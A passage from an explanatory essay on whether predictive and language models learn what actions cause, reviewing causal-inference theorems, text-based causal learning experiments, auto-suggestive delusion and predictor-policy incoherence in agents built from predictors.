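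Cifuentes also shows that it is enough for the agent to choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures, rather than handle every combination of successes and failures that adds up to at most k. With these simpler goals, a sufficiently reliable agent that doesn't randomise gives estimates whose error falls as one over the number of attempts, apart from a logarithmic factor. The earlier bound falls only as one over the square root of that number.

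Oddly, the result also holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can achieve them without finding out that it has. For the goals used in the proof, it does best by making one informed choice at the start and then acting at random until it happens to reach the right states. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result can also fail if goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, the best policies for such goals don't depend on the transition probabilities, so an optimal agent needn't know them.

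Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from observations. The agent bets on what it would observe after a given sequence of actions, and it has to do well only on average over a set of bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the wrong side a fraction w of the time loses 0.75w of the best possible success rate, so a 3% loss means it picks the wrong side 4% of the time. An agent with low average losses must therefore be right about most bets that aren't close to even.

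To bet well, an agent must therefore remember differences it can no longer see. A guard who watches someone lock a door or leave it unlocked may see the same closed door afterward. If the guard's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, the guard must bet the same way in both cases and will lose one of the bets. But Nayebi also proves that simple bets may reveal only which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is. To recover the probability, an outsider has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and vary the odds until the agent switches.

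When the agent sees the full state, low average regret on either-or goals like those in the 2025 theorem gives approximate transition probabilities, even if the agent randomises. Nayebi makes explicit that these probabilities count as interventional, and therefore causal, only if choosing an action is equivalent to imposing it from outside. If the two differ slightly, the difference adds to the error. Even perfect interventional probabilities generally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

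*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* adds to the converse result, that a causal model is enough to find good policies. It treats a change in conditions as an intervention on a causal model, and its planner tracks both the likely state of the world and which change has probably occurred. A planner with a suitable causal model can thus prepare for changes it hasn't been told about.

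### How far the premise holds

The theorems link knowledge of what actions cause to competence across a whole family of goals or conditions. To recover the probability for one lever, though, Richens and colleagues need the agent to do well only on goals that involve that lever. A predictor with false beliefs about what some actions do will therefore do badly on some goals, but these may not be the dangerous ones.

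A system that succeeds at only one thing may fall outside the theorems. It could have memorised a sequence of actions that works under present conditions, much as the imitation burglar copies an expert's moves. It would have a very high failure rate on most other goals, so its behaviour needn't contain accurate probabilities for anything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required competence, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't identify the true model. Narrow or brittle systems may be easier to defeat, but these proofs don't show that they are harmless.

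The proofs also don't show that a system with a causal model will plan. Richens and colleagues say their proofs establish that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a vast lookup table that lists a good action for every goal and history would contain the same information without comparing any outcomes. The traffic model that predicts the effects of its own announcements also has causal knowledge, but the road authority makes the decision. A causal model makes it possible to compute good plans for many objectives, but some process still has to choose an objective and compute a plan.

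A language model that produces a poor plan may still have knowledge of what the actions would do. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned an accurate world model and still fail at its goals because it makes mistakes when it plans. Tests based on its behaviour would then underestimate its knowledge. Better planning software, or a person who asks the language model about one step at a time, might use that knowledge effectively.

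## Can a model learn what actions do from text?

The third premise of the safety argument is that predictors have no correct model of what actions cause, because they have learned only from passive data. A base model is the clearest test case, because it has never acted and nobody has trained it on the results of what it wrote. But people produced most of its training text, and many of them were reporting what happened when they did something.

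### Pearl's verdict and the reply to it

Pearl (2018) wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that machine learning systems worked almost entirely in a statistical mode and so could not reason about interventions. He said no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

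Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, applies this verdict to language models and calls it their "causal ceiling". He argues that next-token prediction amounts to finding Granger causes. One series of events, A, Granger-causes another, B, if A's past improves a forecast of B that already uses B's past. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't start one. Bai concludes that a model trained only on passive data can't really reason about interventions, and that when it writes about what would happen if someone acted, it imitates how people write about causes. He thinks that adding reinforcement learning and search would at most improve the imitation. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) likewise treats being limited to association as a documented feature of how current systems are built.

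The causal hierarchy theorem supports this conclusion only if the training data are observational, and, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, passive data need not be. Suppose the town's records of shorts and ice cream are written in sentences. Some describe ordinary days, and others describe days when an organiser drew lots to decide who would wear shorts. Then:

P(ice cream | shorts, ordinary day) = 0.73

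P(ice cream | shorts, lots drawn) = 0.45

Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, but the second equals P(ice cream | do(shorts)). Next-token training penalises a model that confuses them. On reports of days when shorts were handed out by lot, a model that gives a purchase a probability of 0.73 has an average log-loss of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives it 0.45. To predict these reports well, the model has to learn the effect of wearing shorts, even though it never hands out shorts itself.

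*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that ordinary probability notation can express questions about causes as well as association. According to the paper, Pearl's claim about systems in a "statistical mode" makes sense if the phrase means dealing only with observational data.

Pearl has accepted part of the reply. In an interview with the science journalist Mackenzie (2023), he said he'd had to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He had not considered that the text used to train ChatGPT and GPT-4 might contain causal information. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a blog post about the interview, quotes his next remark, that the programs "can simply cite" this information, and describes the concession as partial.

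Most written reports of actions don't describe trials, however. Someone on a repair forum may have replaced a fuse because it looked burnt, so the result is better evidence about replacing burnt fuses than about replacing fuses in general. But writers often give their reasons, which a table of only actions and outcomes leaves out. If a post mentions that the fuse looked burnt, a reader can correct for that confounder. Text can also mislead because people are probably more likely to write about a repair that worked.

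### Predicting writers who have goals

People write documents to achieve goals in the world, but language models are trained only on the documents, not on the writers' states of mind. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can still infer what kind of person probably wrote the text so far, and that this inference affects how the model continues it, much as a person's intentions affect what they write. He surveys evidence that language models represent writers' intentions, beliefs and goals, though he describes the models of the time as error-prone.

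Suppose a letter begins with a complaint about rats in a barn. A model can predict the rest more easily if it infers that the writer wants to get rid of the rats and believes that a cat will help. Some grasp of what each step in a plan is meant to achieve therefore helps a model predict the plan step by step.

But training rewards a model for representing what the writer believed, whether or not it was true. A model will predict an eighteenth-century physician's notes better if it has learned that such physicians credited recoveries to bloodletting. A model trained on many writers will learn many incompatible accounts of what actions do. Only other text, such as reports of trials or arguments between writers, can provide evidence for one account over another. Even then, the simulator view suggests that the account in the model's output may depend on which writer the prompt implies.

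### Causal facts and the parrot objection

Text could give a model several kinds of knowledge about actions. The model might have read a stated causal fact, such as that sunshine increases ice cream sales and clothes don't. It might have learned a general method, so that it averages over the weather correctly when given a new table of weather, clothes and sales. Or it might know how large an effect would be in a town that nobody has written about.

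Different plans need different kinds of knowledge. To put out a fire in a frying pan, it is enough to know that a lid cuts off the air. Choosing the dose of a new drug requires an accurate number and usually a method for finding it.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models "cannot be causal", but accepted that the models could have picked up causal facts. An ordinary structural causal model might have variables for sun, shorts and ice cream. They defined a *meta* model, whose variables encode causal facts about other models, such as the fact that sun increases ice-cream sales. Since people write such facts down, a system can learn them by association. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that this explains language models' correct answers to causal questions, and they compared the models to parrots reciting what they have heard. Their tests suggested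 that the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

For the safety argument, it often doesn't matter whether a model recites a correct belief or derives it. For example, if a model suggests covering a fire with a lid, the lid works either way. The difference matters when a plan depends on an effect that nobody has described, because the model then has to derive it.

Early results fit the parrot account fairly well. On an episode of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast with the researchers Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, one speaker recalled his surprise when a GPT model correctly answered that smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. A model could have picked up both facts from its training text. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) summarises more systematic tests from 2023 and 2024. GPT models did well on commonsense causal questions. Models were less accurate on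 CLadder, a set of formal questions covering all three of Pearl's levels, and close to chance on Corr2Cause, which tests what causal conclusions follow from statements about correlations. The models of that period seem to have learned many causal facts but been poor at inferring new ones.

Later results are more mixed. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, report that models from several developers are highly accurate at picking the more likely cause or effect of an event described in a few sentences. They do much worse when they have to judge how much each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text. Advanced models do very well on a set of counterfactual questions, but each question typically changes only one premise.

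GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, possibly because writers mark causal links with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often made the opposite mistake and answered that the text lacked information when it contained enough.

Zhao and colleagues found few benchmarks on interventions, and those they list draw mainly on commonsense questions, Wikipedia and news. Most of the models in these studies had also received further training after next-token prediction. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a base model has learned about the effects of unfamiliar actions.

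### Does next-token training teach a method?

The philosopher Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn causal structure by a method that closely resembles experiment. To find out which switch controls a lamp, one can flip one switch, leave the others alone and see whether the lamp changes. Pietsch calls reasoning from such comparisons variational induction. In his account, training on varied text makes similar comparisons between words. For example, "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" continues with "Hund". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the continuation, but replacing "word" with "token" doesn't. A model that fails to learn which replacements matter will have a higher loss, so training gradually corrects it.

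He applies the same reasoning to the weather. Suppose rain always makes the street wet, and raincoats accompany wet streets 95% of the time. A model that can use both clues should learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them at all causes errors that it would avoid by using rain alone.

This works only because the text records the rain. If the text mentions raincoats and wet streets but never rain, as in the town where nobody recorded the weather, raincoats are the best available clue to wet streets, and training will teach the model to rely on them.

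Pietsch rules this case out by requiring that every other relevant circumstance either stay the same or be reflected in the text. He admits that this condition can fail, and that the text may omit a speaker's psychology or situation. He thinks the success of language models justifies the assumption in hindsight. But a model that predicts wet streets from raincoats also succeeds as long as nobody interferes with the raincoats. Success at predicting text can't show that a model has found causes when a correlation would have predicted the text equally well.

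His account is more convincing as an explanation of how models generalise. A model that has learned which words in a repair manual affect the outcome can apply what it learned to a sentence it has never seen. Training text also contains far more variation than any single table, including many cases in which someone did change one thing at a time. Whether models can reliably learn what actions do in this way is an empirical question.

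### An experiment with reversed correlations

Xun tested whether training on interventions teaches a model the direction of an effect. The experiment used artificial worlds, each a structural causal model with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, the correlation between two variables had the opposite sign from the causal effect, which is a form of Simpson's paradox. A hidden variable Z affected both X and Y:

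X = 0.9 × A × tanh(Z) + noise

Y = −0.9 × B × tanh(Z) + C × tanh(X) + noise

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and A, B and C set the strength of each influence. Z pushes X and Y in opposite directions, while X itself raises Y. For example, X could be the dose of a useful drug, Z the severity of an illness and Y the patient's health. The sickest patients get the highest doses, so higher doses are associated with worse health, even though giving any patient more of the drug would improve their health. In one of the test worlds, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86.

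Xun trained small language models of 25.7 million parameters from scratch on records written in a vocabulary of 41 tokens. In each prompt, Xun gave a model four records from one world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value. Xun asked this for five values of X and checked whether a line fitted to the answers sloped the right way.

In the first experiment, all the records in the prompt were observational. Six models differed in how much of their training data came from interventions:

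| Share of interventional training samples | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 |

More interventional data did not help the models get the sign right. Xun attributes the 0.5 in the first row to blind guessing. As the share of interventional data rose, the slope steepened from 0.169 to 0.384 in magnitude but kept the wrong sign. Xun concludes that the models learned the size of the response from interventions and copied its direction from the records in the prompt.

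The scores are weaker evidence against the models than they look. They come in tenths, and other early tests in the study used ten worlds, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.5 may amount to three worlds. The models also couldn't work out the answer from the prompt, because four observations from an unfamiliar world don't determine which way X moves Y, however many interventions in other worlds a model has seen. Their best available general rule was to follow the correlation, which was misleading here. Xun notes that the rule usually gives the right answer, since only about one in n randomly chosen questions concerns a confounded pair, where n is the number of variables. The models relied on it more as training went on.

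A second experiment varied the evidence in the prompt. Xun trained three models the same way, entirely on interventional samples, and tested each on the same 50 worlds. The first model's prompts contained only observations, the second's contained both observations and trials (records of what happened when someone set X), and the third's contained only trials.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
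|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and trials | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Trials only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four wrong answers in the last row are no more than chance would produce, since even a perfect reader of such noisy records would get the sign wrong about 9% of the time. The middle row is more surprising, because those prompts contained the evidence needed to answer. Increasing the number of trials in them from two to four didn't help. But when Xun deleted the observations from the prompts and left the trained model unchanged, the model got seven of nine worlds right, which shows that it could use the trials and that the observations had been preventing it.

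In further tests, the model did gradually worse as the number of observations alongside the trials increased. It gave the right direction in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two, and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros restored most of the lost performance, so the misleading values hurt performance more than the format of the observations did.

The test design could have inflated the 41 correct answers, because X raised Y in every test world and a model that always answered "up" would have scored 50. On 50 confounded worlds that Xun adapted from CLadder, the models did tend to answer "up" regardless of the evidence. In the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, the model trained with trials alone was wrong 24 times, and the model that had also seen observations was wrong 25 times. Xun then retrained the models on worlds where the effect could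 go either way. On familiar kinds of worlds, the model that saw only trials now inferred the direction from them, while the model that also saw observations gave nearly flat answers. This improvement did not carry over to the CLadder worlds, where the models were still biased towards "up".

It's hard to say how much of this applies to real language models. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds when the prompt mixed both kinds of evidence, compared with 3 of 50 with trials alone. But most of the larger model's answers with trials alone were nearly flat, and only 14 were right. Xun can't say whether the model's size or its training recipe caused this. More importantly, the toy records contained no explanations. Real text includes statistics textbooks, arguments about confounding and explanations of why a trial deserves more weight than a survey.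 Such material might teach a model to discount the correlations that misled Xun's models. The experiment does show that training on interventional data isn't always enough, and that a model can have a causal skill but fail to use it when the prompt also contains a misleading correlation.

### Do models know the numbers?

A model can use a correct method and still get the wrong answer if its inputs are inaccurate. Suppose a model identifies sun as the confounder in the first town and applies the adjustment formula properly, but estimates that 80% of days are sunny when only half are. It will calculate the chance of an ice-cream sale when shorts are imposed as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, when the right answer is 0.45.

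Plečko and colleagues tested whether language models know probabilities of this kind. They built 169 tasks from ten large datasets about the US population, covering subjects from income and health to drug use and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model had to estimate the distribution of one variable given another, such as marijuana use by age. In the other 94, it had to estimate a distribution given two to five facts about a person.

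The researchers asked the questions in two ways. In the first, they asked the model, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". In the second, they asked it to choose the probability from a set of ranges, most of them five percentage points wide. A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the survey data. A score of zero meant they were no better than a baseline that treated all answers as equally likely. In the 94 harder tasks, the baseline was instead to always choose the more common answer if that did better.

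| Way of asking | Best score, one known fact | Best score, two to five known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the person | 22 | 17 |
| Ask for the probability | 41 | 33 |

These scores are for models whose weights are public. Two of OpenAI's models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better on a subset of 63 of the harder tasks. But a forecaster who knew only how common each outcome was overall would have scored 46 on that subset. If scores were measured relative to this forecaster's, all the models would have scored about zero. Further training on samples from the surveys helped only a little. Base models performed similarly to versions trained to follow instructions, so that training doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

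Plečko and colleagues argue that this undermines causal inference too, because a model with the wrong probabilities may get the effects of interventions wrong even if its causal diagram is correct. They conclude that language models' knowledge of interventions is also limited.

The argument applies to models that have to calculate an effect from a diagram and population statistics, but not to a model that has read the result of an experiment. Someone can know from a trial that a drug halves the risk of a heart attack without knowing how many people take the drug or how many have heart attacks. The benchmark asked no questions about interventions, and the researchers did not test whether the models knew the right causal diagrams. Some of the shortfall may also come from how the models express their knowledge, since rewording the question nearly doubled the best scores.

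A model with wrong numbers can also reach some correct causal conclusions. The model that overestimates the number of sunny days gets 0.66 whether shorts are imposed or banned, so it correctly predicts that handing out shorts won't increase ice cream sales. A planner choosing between two actions often needs to know only which works better.

### Which effects text teaches well

Text is a good source of knowledge about actions that many people have tried and described, especially actions that have much the same result everywhere. Manuals, recipes and programming forums describe what many such actions do, and published trials add effects that casual observers could not have found. For these actions, the third premise is false even of base models. The premise has to hold in every dangerous domain, so one harmful plan made up of well-documented steps is enough to refute it.

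Text is a poor source when an action's effect depends on local conditions that nobody has described, such as how the staff of a particular hospital will respond to a new alarm. It is also poor when all the written evidence is correlational or most writers make the same mistake. It is uncertain how reliably a model can learn from text a method for working out new effects. The older language models did badly on formal tests of this, and the toy experiment doesn't show how much better a model would do after reading explanations as well as records.

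Text may answer only part of Pearl's question about cigarettes. A model can learn from written reports what followed past tobacco taxes and smoking restrictions. To predict what a complete ban would do in a particular country, it also has to make assumptions about how that country resembles the places in the reports, and the reports alone may not show whether those assumptions are true.

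## What goes wrong when a predictor is used to choose actions?

A predictor only gives probabilities, however much it has learned about actions from text. To make an agent from it, someone has to add a rule that turns those probabilities into choices. The obvious rules can produce a poor agent even when the model predicts its training data as well as possible.

### Two ways to make an agent from a predictor

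The simplest rule for choosing actions is imitation. Developers train a model on records of what capable people did, use it to estimate how likely such a person would be to take each possible action next, and sample an action from those probabilities. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves, and software that plays those moves is a chess-playing agent.

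The other rule is to condition on success. Developers train the model on records of good and bad play, each beginning with a marker for the final result. To get an action, they put the marker for success first and sample what comes next. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model for games and control tasks, works this way.

Conditioning on success is different from choosing what causes success. Bayes' rule shows why:

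P(A | success) = P(A) × P(success | A) / P(success)

P(success | A) comes from observation, so it includes any confounding. In the town where sun makes people wear shorts and buy ice cream, people wear shorts on half of all days, and they buy ice cream on 45% of all days and 73% of the days they wear shorts. An agent conditioned on a sale would hand out shorts with probability 0.5 × 0.73 / 0.45 = 0.81, although wearing shorts doesn't cause sales. Ortega and colleagues trace this error to the hidden factor, which here is the weather. Of the days with a sale, 89% are sunny, but the agent's goal of making a sale doesn't make sun more likely.

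The term P(A) leads to poor choices even without a confounder, because it reflects how often people took an action rather than how well it works. Suppose one mountain road is always open and another is open half the time, but only 1% of drivers take the reliable one. About 2% of the drivers who get across took the reliable road, so an agent conditioned on getting across will choose it only about 2% of the time.

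### Auto-suggestive delusion

Imitation causes its own kind of error when the people whose actions were recorded knew something that is missing from the model's input. The model then treats its own action as evidence about a fact it has not observed, which Ortega and colleagues call an *auto-suggestive delusion*.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stock trader. A private source tells her whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. She buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so she always makes a profit. A model trains on records of her trades and profits that leave out the private source.

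The model predicts these records as well as anyone could without the source. Before each trade, it gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. After each trade, it gives profit a probability of 1, and it is always right. Then someone lets the model trade. It picks "buy" or "sell" at random, so it loses half the time, yet after every order it still predicts a certain profit:

P(profit | buy) = P(rise | buy) = 1

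P(profit | do(buy)) = P(rise) = 0.5

The model's buy order comes from a random draw, so it gives no information about the stock, unlike the trader's order, which reveals that the stock will rise.

To avoid the delusion, the model's own action has to count as an intervention. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result that followed. Ortega and colleagues compare two ways to update beliefs about θ, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

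P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The first update is right for someone watching the expert. It includes P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would take this action, so the observer learns about θ from the action itself. The second update is right for an agent that chose the action without knowing θ. It drops that term, so the agent learns only from the results of its actions. The agent then samples its next action using these updated beliefs.

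In a single trade, the delusion distorts only the forecast, because the order has already been placed, but over many steps it also distorts the choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler facing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts by giving each a probability of 0.2.

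Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is bad, so the probability that it is the best should fall to 0.08. But an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best, so if the imitator counts its own play as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss. Playing any machine makes it look better to this imitator, whether it wins or loses.

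The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-play runs with the mistaken update. In one of these runs, it chose machine 3 on 19 of the 20 plays and won five times. In three runs with the correct update, it tried more machines at first and then mostly played the best one. Six runs are too few to measure how often each method fails, but the arithmetic explains why the imitator gets stuck when it uses the mistaken update.

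The same thing can happen in text. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually seen the name somewhere, so a name in human writing is good evidence of who the author is. The model's guess then becomes part of its input, and the model may go on to write as if Maxwell were certainly the author.

### Training that removes the delusion

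Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual teaching*, which requires an expert to be present during training. Each step works as follows:

1. The expert sees the hidden fact, and the model does not.
2. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take, then samples an action of its own.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the model gave to that action.
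4. The environment responds to the model's action, and training raises the probability the model gives to the result.

Suppose the model buys a stock and has to place a second order before it sees the result of the first. A model trained on the trader's records would be certain that the trader would buy again. Under counterfactual teaching, the trader says "buy" half the time and "sell" half the time, whatever the model's first order was. The model therefore learns that its own orders are not evidence about the stock.

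Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model sells where the recorded trader bought, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a sale. Switching to a recording in which she sold would bring the delusion back, because she sold only when the stock was about to fall. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem, and said that solving it requires assumptions about the hidden factors.

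Seeing part of what the expert knew reduces the delusion, just as a weather report reduced the false gain from shorts. Suppose the model also reads a news report that correctly predicts the stock's direction nine times in ten. The trader's recorded orders agree with the report 90% of the time, so the model's will too, and they will match the stock's movement with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model still predicts a profit with certainty, but the gap between its forecast and its results shrinks from 0.50 to 0.18. With a report that is right 99 times in 100, the gap is 0.02. For language models, Ortega and colleagues warn that the effect may still be large where the text is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more.

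### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues describe another error, which can occur even when the model sees everything relevant. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so the best strategy is to choose diamonds throughout. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence loses.

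Suppose a model trains on the games of people who choose every card at random. If they start with a diamond, they have a 1/4 chance of following it with two more, so they win a quarter of these games. If they start with a heart, they win half. Among winning games:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

An agent conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But it would win every time if it started with a diamond, because it would then always play two more, as happens in every winning game that starts with a diamond. It often starts with a heart anyway because it chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest.

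Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It makes agents too cautious, because they avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. The agent in the card game still does better than the people it learned from, winning 2/3 of its games while they won 3/8 of theirs.

A few skilled players in the records don't help much. If one player in a hundred always chooses diamonds and the rest choose at random, the chance that the agent starts with a diamond rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. An opening diamond is still most likely to come from a player who will waste it. But if the records include the skilled players' names, a user can ask the model to continue a game as one of them, and it will play perfectly. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence might help explain why language models need careful prompts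 to perform well.

### Similar errors in language models

Several experiments have found that language models do worse after making mistakes, as one would expect if they treat their own output as evidence. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the main test kept a correct total for 15 turns less than half the time.

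The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they included, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suspect this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way. In human writing, a page full of mistakes probably has a careless author who will make more. The models had all the facts they needed, so any delusion here would be about the writer rather than the world.

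"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem in Sinha and colleagues' tests. But in a later paper, *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10–20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the failed ones, and telling the models that the earlier attempts were wrong did not remove the effect.

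Invented facts match the Maxwell example more closely. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more reliable. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one, which implies that the chance after an unsupported claim fell from about 0.80 to 0.50. Unsupported claims may cluster partly because some topics are hard, although the clustering remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

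*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they can correct the same errors when someone else presents them. On one set of mathematics problems, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction when the errors came from outside. A model that took its own statements as evidence would behave like this, but so would a model that had rarely seen writers correct themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* favours the second explanation. None of these studies hid a known fact from the model and measured how its own actions changed its beliefs about that fact, so they don't establish that auto-suggestive delusion is the cause.

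### Retraining a model on its own actions

Predictor-policy incoherence fades if developers retrain the model on its own games. In the simplest version, they let the agent play many games and train the model on the ones it wins. Policy gradients, a more common way to train on results, adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

In the card game, the first agent starts with a diamond with probability 1/3 and then always wins. If it starts with a heart, it wins half the time. Among its winning games, the share that start with a diamond is:

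(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

A model retrained on these games will start with a diamond half the time. The same calculation with 1/2 in place of 1/3 gives 2/3, and the next round gives 4/5. Each round doubles the odds of the better card.

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First agent conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
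| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds, if the agent sees the current state and either succeeds or fails at the end. The original model must also give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The incoherence shrinks to zero as retraining continues.

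The proof works backwards from the last choice. When only one choice remains, each round of retraining multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The reliable mountain road, which started with 1% of the traffic, would become the agent's usual choice after seven rounds. Once the agent makes its last choice well, the same argument applies to the choice before it.

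Retraining on successes can fail if some actions have no probability of being chosen. It can't find a road that no driver ever took. It would also fail in the card game if the agent always played the more probable card, because the agent would start every game with a heart and never win with diamonds.

One round of retraining is enough, in principle, to correct auto-suggestive delusion. The model chooses its orders without knowing what the stock will do, so half of its purchases make a profit and half make a loss. These results provide interventional grounding, and a model that learns from them will give profit a probability of 0.5. The new records must include the losses, because keeping only the profitable trades would recreate the trader's original records and the delusion with them. Retraining makes the model's forecasts accurate, but the model makes no more money because it still lacks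 the trader's private information.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random one each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. A small model trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open after it had flipped the last few switches, even though it didn't have the code.

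The researchers measured the delusion by the KL divergence between the model's predictions about the lock opening and the true probabilities, where a higher value means the two are further apart. After the model was retrained on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, the divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random actions opened 0.05%, so the model trained on the experts' games had learned a great deal from them despite the delusion.

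Another experiment used a model with 2.68 million parameters, trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and conditioned on winning. The model was then retrained twice on 10,000 of its own games against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. Incoherence is the divergence between the model's moves with and without the instruction to win.

| Model conditioned on winning | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
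|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after retraining, and most of the improvement came from the first round. Its incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only what happens after very many rounds, but it means the experiment didn't show that lower incoherence caused the better play.

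Retraining a model on its own output works only if the data include the results of that output. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text is posted online and ends up in later training data, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions. Artificial mistakes may not be a good substitute for real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models barely improved even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake after identifying it. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the inserted errors and the models' own.

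### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

A larger model trained on more of the trader's records would still predict a certain profit after each order, because every order in the records was followed by a profit. The share of wins that start with a diamond would get closer to 1/3 if the data included a million more random card games. In both cases the model's predictions are already correct for the people in the data, and the error comes from using them for an agent that has different information or will play differently. Ortega and colleagues say that no amount of data or model flexibility removes the bias from hidden factors. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not remove it.

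Different data would help, such as records that include the trader's private source, or trades that someone placed at random. In the card game, the records could show which players were skilled.

Player2's *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, a recent blog post about a model that plays video games, seems to conflict with this. It says that increasing model size and data "naturally mitigates causal confusion". Behaviour cloning means imitating a person by predicting what they would do, and causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the person's action but doesn't cause it. For example, a model might learn to brake when the brake light is on, because drivers who are already braking usually keep braking.

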